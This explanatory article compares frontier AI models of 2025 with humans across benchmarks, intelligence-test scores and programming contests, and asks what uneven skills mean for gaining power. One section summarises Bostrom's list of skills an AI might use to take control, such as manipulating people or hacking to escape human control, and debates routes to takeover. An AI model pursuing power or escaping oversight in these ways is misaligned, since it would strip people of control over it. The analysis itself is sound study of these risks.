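# Where the frontier AI models of 2025 exceeded humans, where they fell short, and what that meant for gaining power

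## What the capability profile is and why it matters for power

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Those of 2025 were large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in very large bodies of text and that developers then train further to converse, write code and work through problems. Their abilities were uneven by human standards. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world final of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. That year Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running an online T-shirt shop in a public experiment, kept clicking in the wrong places and reported that a bug had disabled the "Publish" button. Human editors corrected its account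 in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*.

A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across many skills. Jaggedness is how uneven that pattern is compared with the human one. The profile matters for power because influence, money and control rarely come from a single skill. Running a company or a fraud requires planning, persuading people, handling money and noticing when something has gone wrong. A system that does two of these very well and a third badly may achieve a great deal or nothing.

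### Where the idea came from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal. This is now called Moravec's paradox. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the observation from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

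Moravec's divide is between thinking and perceiving. A 2023 field experiment found a finer divide within a single office job. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "jagged technological frontier". The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Each consultant first did a task without AI to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

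Half of the group, 385 people, received 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe, a kind of work GPT-4 had handled well in pretests. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that held crucial details. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4, given the materials and the instructions, would reach the wrong conclusion.

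| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the work than those without it and worked 25.1 per cent faster. On the brand case, their share of correct answers was about 19 percentage points lower. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

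The experiment shows that one profession included both kinds of task, at a difficulty its designers judged comparable. It doesn't show how common the failing kind was, since the researchers built a single case and adjusted it until GPT-4 could not solve it. It also measures people working with a model. Some of the loss on the brand case came from consultants who relied on GPT-4 too heavily, and a more skeptical group might have lost less.

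Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the adjective to the models. In a post of 25 July 2024, he used "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but still answer wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits him with coining the term. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks the consultant study probably inspired it. Ethan Mollick, one of its authors, pointed Karpathy to the paper within minutes of the post, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it before.

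Such failures surprise people because human skills come in clusters. Someone who is good at one thing is usually passable at related things, so an employer who hires a champion programmer does not check that she can fill in a web form. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, points out that this inference fails for AI systems. Because humans have uneven skills too, Morris and colleagues compare a model with a whole group of people, and count it as smooth if it is strong and weak at the same things as the group.

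Whether the unevenness will last is a matter of dispute. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk of October 2025, gives several reasons to expect that it will:

- Developers can train a model hard on work whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and code. Business strategy offers no such signal, because the result may take years to appear.
- A code base is text, and a user can paste it into a model. The knowledge needed to run a university's finances sits in clumsy portals, outdated guidance and the heads of colleagues.
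- A research team wants its model to succeed, whereas a model that works on the open web or for an army meets people who are trying to make it fail.
- Some work requires a body, including a surprising amount of work that looks purely mental, such as planning an event.

Those who expect the gaps to close usually answer that AI will take over AI research, and that a system could then fix its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but accept that it may be temporary. Toner's list of reasons for delay fits the 2025 profile well, but she says that none of these tasks has to stay out of AI's reach.

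### Agents, tests and the word "superhuman"

In the T-shirt shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked as an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Either the model or the harness can cause a failure. The staff who ran the shop experiment traced most of Gemini's trouble to the model, which misused a tool for locating buttons on the screen, but AI Digest's editors conceded that the harness had also been faulty at one point.

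Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which compare systems by scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. One well-known benchmark consists of over eight thousand arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The Yale Review describes two ways a high score can mislead. First, the questions may have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did far better on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones. Second, exams written for people are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet, so a pass may predict much less about a model's work than about a person's.

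A comparison with people also needs a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The group may be average adults, experts or champions, and the choice can settle the result. Morris and colleagues express a model's score as

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the average of the human group and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its members differ. A z of 0 means average, and a z of 1 means one standard deviation better than average.

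On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics examination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its score was therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (z = 1.99), which is roughly the top 3 per cent of the human group if scores follow a normal distribution. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, the same model scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 per cent. Its z was −1.02, roughly the bottom 16 per cent on the same assumption.

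Morris and colleagues treat the AIME group as experts, but its members are high-school students who qualified through an earlier contest. A score described as "better than experts" could therefore also be described as "better than gifted teenagers." A group of professional mathematicians would probably set a higher bar.

Morris and colleagues define a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, with extreme values capped. The index is zero for a model that is equally far above or below people at every task. Gemini 3 Pro raised the puzzle score to 75 per cent, above the human average, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. An index built on two tasks only demonstrates the method, but it shows how a weakness of one model can disappear in its successor.

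Time and tools matter as much as the choice of people. At the programming final, OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students, but it combined GPT-5 with an unreleased experimental model and needed nine attempts at the hardest problem. Morris and colleagues note that their method compares an unaided model with unaided people, although in practice both would have calculators and search engines. The word "superhuman" conveys very little without details of who the people were, how long each side had and what each could use.

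Most of the evidence from 2025 concerns five models: OpenAI's o3 (released in April) and GPT-5 (August), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) and Gemini 3 Pro (November), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November). In April, Mollick described o3 and Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He meant that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to tell where they could be trusted. Models have improved considerably since then. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 stood at 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The gain in the thirteen months after GPT-5 was about 70% of the gain in the twenty-nine months before it.

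### Skills that could bring power

A power-relevant skill is one that could help its holder gain influence, resources or control over others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list of these skills in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked which abilities would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world, and called them superpowers. The uses below follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter.

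| Superpower | What the system would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's actions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
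| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the other aims |

Bostrom meant these superpowers as abilities relative to other agents, so a system could lose one because its rivals improved, even if the system itself hadn't changed. The decisive strategic advantage that his argument leads to, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, is also relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. A decisive strategic advantage is a very high standard, and a system could do great harm without meeting it, for example by destroying much of humanity and itself in the process.

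Bostrom's list was a thought experiment about a machine far beyond any that existed in 2014. With the models of 2025, the more practical question is how much power a system gains if it is strong in some of these skills and weak in others.

One argument is that a single great strength may be enough for an AI system to gain power, because the system can use one skill to acquire others. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a system with extreme powers of persuasion could recruit human researchers to improve it, and that a system skilled at hacking or commerce could get the money to hire them. On this view, a system's weaknesses only determine what help it needs from others.

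The opposite view is that a route to power, meaning a chain of steps that could turn skills into influence, resources or control, fails at its weakest step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). He thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources unpunished. Wealth does not give a firm control if the firm cannot defend it. He made an exception for very fast changes in capability, especially ones that took most of the world by surprise.

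How much a missing skill matters depends largely on whether someone else can supply it. Readers of the same post argued over the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down two empires. Some objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and had brought diseases to which they themselves were immune. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, answered that an AI system would have human allies too.

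Morris and colleagues reach a related conclusion about present-day models. A very jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it still depends on people, which arguably lowers the risk that it escapes human control. The same profile could raise the risk of misuse. A criminal may gain a good deal from a model that writes code better than he does, even if it can't use a web browser, because he can do that himself.

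## Scoring the whole profile against human ability

To compare a model's whole profile with the human one, researchers have to choose which abilities to count and how to combine the scores. The method of combining them can change the result on its own. In late 2025, two papers combined the same GPT-5 test results in different ways. One put the model at 57 per cent of the level of a well-educated adult, and the other put it at 24 per cent.

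### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The higher figure comes from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define AGI as a system with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they test for it with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people. Their list of abilities follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that almost all major clinical intelligence tests now draw on. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many tests and recording which scores rose and fell together.

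Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this tradition and made each worth 10 points out of 100. Each ability consists of narrower tasks. Long-term memory storage, for example, includes summarising the end of a story that the user shared the day before.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Part of culture |
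| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound, most of images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts; part of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All visual reasoning and scanning; part of the rest |
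| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetics, rhythm and music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten tasks, including reaction time and moving a pointer |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Yet most of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from that second group, including 19 from reasoning, hearing, vision and working memory.

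The scale stops at human level, so GPT-5 would have received the same 10 points for mathematics if it had been better than every mathematician alive. The total is therefore useful for finding gaps but a poor way to find superhuman skills. It also depends on the choice of tests, which are in English and leave out physical skills, and on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one option among many. Some tasks have looser marking rules than others, and they accept that different graders could reach different totals.

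They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Developers work around such gaps with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets a user supply the whole history of a project each time instead of relying on the model's memory. A search engine makes up for unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these substitutes are inefficient and fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience. People also rely on notebooks and search engines, however, so a test without them may underrate what a model can do in an office, and the low memory scores describe the model itself better than a product built around it.

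### The effect of a single zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up. In a simple average, full marks for mathematics can make up for having no memory at all, whereas in people and in machines a missing part often limits the whole. He replaces the average with the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities, each between 0 and 1, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. As p goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest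 score.

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and its other nine scores have a geometric mean of about 58 per cent. Including memory storage at one in a million lowers the mean to about 15 per cent. (Fourati reports 16, because he uses a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57.) His final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

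| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The measure is very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, while its geometric mean would rise from about 15 to about 54. Fourati considers this an advantage because it shows developers which gap to close first.

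It also makes the result depend on the number substituted for zero. Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole points, so a score of 0 out of 10 could mean no memory storage or a very small amount. A floor of 1 per cent would fit their results equally well, and it would raise GPT-5's coherence measure to about 36 per cent. The same formula would give a deaf adult with full marks in the other nine abilities about 38 per cent, which is a poor measure of her general intelligence.

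Fourati believes that even 24 per cent is generous. When he applies the geometric mean inside each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 per cent to 19, because one of its five parts is zero. This could also be a flaw in the method, since any ability divided finely enough will have a part that scores zero. As outside support, he points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different units, and an easier benchmark would have matched the higher figure.

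The right mean depends on whether something else can make up for the AI system's weaknesses. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) models a job as a chain of tasks whose success rates multiply. Suppose a job has three tasks, which an AI system completes 100, 100 and 10 per cent of the time and a person completes 60, 60 and 90 per cent of the time. Alone, the AI system finishes the job 10 per cent of the time and the person about 32 per cent. If each task goes to whichever of them is better at it, they finish the job 90 per cent of the time. Coey adds that messy jobs are hard to split this way, and that the benefit shrinks when tasks the AI system does well are bundled with tasks it does badly.

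### Measuring the unevenness itself

Neither total measures how uneven a model is. A system that scored 57 per cent on every ability would have the same AGI score as GPT-5 but a flat profile. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 measures only the spread of a model's scores, whatever their average.

The calculation starts from the z-scores described earlier, which express a model's result in human standard deviations above or below the human average. Morris and colleagues clip each one at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

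z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores, which with only two tasks is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on the AIME exam and −1.02 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a gap of 3.01, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored +2.29 and +0.47 on the same tasks, which gives an index of 0.91. Its average z-score was also higher, at 1.38 compared with 0.49, so the newer model was both better and more even.

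Those figures compare the models with selected high-school students on the exam and with a more ordinary group on the puzzles. Ordinary adults would probably solve almost none of the exam, so compared with them, both models would reach the limit of +3 on it. The index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. It is still lower for Gemini 3 Pro, but the size of each number depends heavily on which people the models are compared with.

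The exam also has a ceiling, because its 15 questions allow a z-score of at most 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best scores are too high to separate systems, a model's scores can only change on its weaker tasks and the index tends to fall. Clipping has a similar effect, because a model ten standard deviations better than people counts the same as one three better. An index built this way can miss the extreme strengths that someone worried about hacking, for example, would want to track.

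By contrast, the AGI scores became slightly more uneven between 2023 and 2025. The standard deviation across the ten abilities was 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5, even though the number of zeros fell from four to one. Coey also thinks the gap between the best and worst performance is growing, since the best keeps improving and every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. But he defines the worst performance as the worst result on any task, and people who look for bad results will keep finding them. Results on two tasks from one company's models are not enough to settle whether the profile is becoming more or less even.

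A fuller index needs a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues compare three sources for that list. There are only ten to twenty cognitive abilities to list, but researchers have not yet shown that a model's scores on them predict how well it does real work. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier to interpret, but official catalogues range from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills. Records of what people use models for would interest policymakers most but would go out of date fastest.

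All of these lists average over many questions, which hides unevenness between similar ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes errors that are local and hard to foresee, where a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. Two models with the same reasoning score could differ a lot in how predictable their mistakes are.

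Newer work has so far produced more methods than results. In March 2026 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published another framework of ten cognitive faculties, with a procedure for comparing AI systems with people on each. Many of the tests did not yet exist, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build them. Hendrycks and colleagues have published no newer result than the 57 per cent for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

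### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A second line of research seems to contradict this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same field (0.79). A model that ranks high in mathematics therefore tends to rank high in coding too, which would be unlikely if its skills were unrelated.

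Researchers usually study such patterns with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what is left, and so on. In the data analysed in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance. Every benchmark contributes to it positively, so it behaves like a single general capability.

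Later studies found that a single factor explained even more of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which examines a snapshot of frontier models, the first component explains 79.4 per cent, and no other component is larger than random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Of two studies from 2023, one found a single factor and the other found three. The *ADELE technical blog* cites that conflict as an example of what happens when tests cover too few kinds of ability.

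A single dominant factor can exist even when models' abilities are very uneven compared with people's, because correlations between test scores show only how models differ from each other. For example, three models might score 50, 70 and 90 per cent on a science exam and 10, 20 and 30 per cent on picture puzzles, while ordinary adults score 30 per cent on the exam and 95 per cent on the puzzles. The models' two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every model is better than ordinary adults at the science exam and far worse at the puzzles.

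Toner gives a real example of such a shared pattern. In late 2024 the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, explains that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has.

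The factor is also strong partly because of how researchers collect the data. Epoch AI warns that its comparisons can include models released years apart. GPT-2 from 2019 is worse than Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 at almost everything, which alone produces high correlations, much as height and vocabulary rise together among children aged four to sixteen. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes part of the correlation to popular benchmarks that measure much the same thing, and proposes adding basic cognitive tasks that they leave out.

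Epoch AI's capabilities index places GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale by estimating the relative difficulty of 41 benchmarks from the results of models tested on more than one of them. The index is useful for ranking models over time, but it doesn't show which skills a model lacks. Its steps also aren't equal in any deep sense. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances on such a scale come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do with IQ.

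### What causes the unevenness, and whether it will last

Toner's four explanations were that some answers are easy to check, some knowledge is hard to write down, some settings contain opponents, and some work needs a body. The ten-ability profile partly supports the first two. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics fit the idea that training works best where a computer can check the answer. But a maze has a checkable answer too, and GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning and scanning, so checkability is not enough. GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes unwritten knowledge a bigger obstacle. A new employee learns over several months whom to ask and which guidance is out of date, while a model that stores nothing has to be told each time.

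The ten abilities don't cover opponents or physical work, so the scores offer no evidence about either. Toner says machines in some laboratories can already mix and measure certain new materials automatically, but her husband, a chemist, spends much of his time in the lab building parts that don't quite work and finding out why.

Developers' priorities are another cause. The second component in Epoch AI's data separated models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models that were good at video and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models filled the top five places, with GPT-5 at the other end. The component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Morris and colleagues suggest that training methods may matter too, since broader data in the first stage might smooth a profile and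 later training on specific goals might sharpen its peaks.

The most common explanation is that evolution shaped human minds for a particular set of tasks, whereas AI systems have different hardware and learn differently. Coey is not satisfied with this explanation, because evolution presumably also rewarded recognising faces, using language and guessing what others think, and AI has steadily caught up with people on all of these. He sees no reason why scientific judgment should be an exception.

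Whether the gaps will close depends partly on what the general factor is. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives everything, so a developer who improves it improves the model at every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger but inconclusive evidence.

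If the contingent view is right, the gaps that are most profitable to close will probably close first, and others may remain until someone pays to close them. Progress could still be broad while investment lasts. If the deep view is right, weak skills should improve without special effort, although a model could remain weaker at them than at its other skills for a long time.

Researchers also disagree about how large the remaining advances must be. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the missing points in the AGI score by the kind of advance needed to earn them: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a full score was unlikely within a year, and they listed models' invented facts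 and difficulty with continual learning among the barriers.

Coey argues that judging a model by its worst mistakes can seem cautious but give a very late warning. If a model's peaks are far above its weakest points, its average will be well beyond human level by the time its worst performance gets there.

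## Programming contests against the best human competitors

Contests can measure skill beyond the ordinary human level, which the ten-ability score leaves out, because they compare models with the strongest people in the field. Programming contests gave some of the clearest results of 2025. The problems are new, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training, and a computer marks every entry the same way.

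### How the contests work

Each problem in an algorithm contest describes a task exactly and is self-contained. Contestants write a program to solve it, and an automatic judge runs the program on hidden test cases within time and memory limits. The hard part is usually finding a method that is both correct and fast enough.

In Problem C at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for example, contestants had to work out how to send liquid through a network of ducts so that a set of reservoirs filled as quickly as possible. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, so there were infinitely many possible settings. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* how Google's system solved the problem. It gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of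 priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. A theorem from game theory then reduced the problem to finding the priorities that restricted the flow most. Those priorities lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve, so a program can find them by repeatedly narrowing its search range.

A heuristic contest has one optimisation problem, such as planning a factory's production, for which no program can find the perfect answer in the time allowed. Every working program earns a score, and contestants spend hours trying to improve theirs. AtCoder, a Japanese programming platform, runs the best-known contests of this kind.

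*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the ICPC and of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) gives the rules of the heuristic final.

| | IOI | ICPC world finals | AtCoder heuristic final |
|---|---|---|---|
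| Entrants | Individual school students | University teams of three, sharing one computer | Individuals |
| Time | Two five-hour sessions | Five hours | Ten hours in 2025, two days in 2026 |
| Problems | Six | Twelve | One |
| Credit | Up to 100 points per problem, with marks for partial solutions | Only for programs that pass every test | Depends on the quality of the solution |
| Repeated attempts | Up to 50 per problem | 20 minutes' penalty for each wrong attempt at a problem the team later solves | Five-minute wait between attempts |

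### The results of 2025

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to an OpenAI researcher cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The system competed in an online track under the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the students. OpenAI had built a specialised model for the 2024 contest, but its 2025 entry combined several general-purpose models that it had not trained for the IOI.

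OpenAI also used a combination of models to solve all twelve problems at the ICPC finals in September. GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 supplied the correct answers to eleven problems, as The Decoder reported, and each passed on the first attempt. Only the hardest problem, which took nine attempts, needed the unreleased model's solution. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, had therefore solved as many problems as the best human team, although it relied on the other model to select its answers. The eight wrong submissions carried a penalty of 160 minutes, but this did not affect the ranking because penalties only break ties and no team had solved twelve.

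Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in which several agents proposed solutions, tested them and built on each other's attempts. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes, which would have put it second among the 139 university teams. Lin and Cheng report that it solved Problem C in the first half hour. No university team solved that problem, but university teams solved both of the problems that Gemini missed.

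The conditions were only partly equal. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the company's models could run code but had no internet access. Neither OpenAI nor Google disclosed how much computing power its system used. Ticong (2025) writes in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* that the AI entries faced the same memory limits and hardware as the students. That presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, since three students at one workstation had far less computing power than the models. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

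A person still held first place in heuristic contests. At AtCoder's final in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, scored about 1.81 trillion points after ten hours, and OpenAI's model scored about 1.65 trillion. His lead was about 9.5 per cent, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), but the points are specific to that problem, so the margin doesn't measure how much better he was in general. The model ran without human help, led for most of the contest and beat every other finalist. OpenAI did not name it, though heise online describes it as comparable to o3. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of contests and was exhausted by the end.

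### How the human lead disappeared

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, an AI agent won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against a field of 804. Competitors had to plan investments in machines that made apples and in machines that made those machines. Sakana AI, the agent's developer, reports that the agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times in four hours. The total cost was about $1,300. The winning program avoided dead ends by rebuilding large parts of its plan at once, a method that the problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had not anticipated. He thought people were still better at the careful analysis in the first stage of the problem, and that the agent had an advantage in how much trial and error it could combine with reasoning.

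Sakana AI's agent won one four-hour contest, which does not make it the best competitor. The same agent had entered earlier contests without winning, and its overall record gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active human competitors.

The AtCoder finals of July 2026 were much more decisive. The organisers of the heuristic final chose a problem intended to favour people and allowed two days for it, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports his estimate and adds that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in the algorithm final a year earlier.

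This time OpenAI entered the algorithm final too, against twelve of the world's best human competitors. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) includes comments from Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. He said that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and had a small harness and no internet access, and that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the problems.

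Even when a model beats everyone overall, the problems that are hard for it can differ from those that are hard for people. The system solved Problem C within about an hour, although none of the twelve finalists solved it in seven hours. It then needed about three hours for Problem D, which at least one finalist also solved.

A month later, Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ran their own system on the IOI problems while the contest was under way, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The NVIDIA run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. The team followed the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors. They say that the system and the students did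 not have equal resources.

The model needed repeated attempts and feedback from the judge to reach gold. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 candidate programs per problem, and software picked ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The judge's marks then guided the next round. In the fifth and last round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, bringing the total to about 1,800 programs per problem. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with a single attempt per problem, well short of the 438.3 required for gold, and 502 after five rounds.

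Scores also varied between runs. Five later runs of a simpler version on the 2026 problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with at least one below Xu's score. On the 2025 problems, a much smaller model, using 3 billion parameters at a time, averaged 468 points after five rounds. In about a year, the skill needed for a gold medal had spread from OpenAI's undisclosed combination of models to a small model with a published method. A company or government that relied on such a skill for an advantage over rivals would soon have lost it.

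### What contest skill is worth outside contests

Contests are strong evidence of peak skill on short problems with checkable answers, under the time limits and submission rules that people face. Lin and Cheng go further, arguing that understanding a complex problem, planning a solution and carrying it out without mistakes are the same skills people need to design drugs or microchips. This is plausible for the parts of that work that someone can define exactly and test on a computer. But a drug designer must also decide which disease mechanism to attack, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was right.

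Much ordinary programming differs from a contest in similar ways. A client often doesn't know what she wants until she has seen a first version. Contestants start with an empty file, while most professional programmers change code that other people wrote, sometimes long ago and for reasons nobody recorded. The worst outcome for a contestant is a low score, but a faulty payment system could lose a company more money than the program was worth.

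Contest skill is therefore most useful for gaining power when whoever has it can check results quickly and fail many times without serious consequences. It would help more with searching for flaws in a private copy of a rival's software than with running the rival's business after a takeover, where many decisions are hard to test and expensive to reverse.

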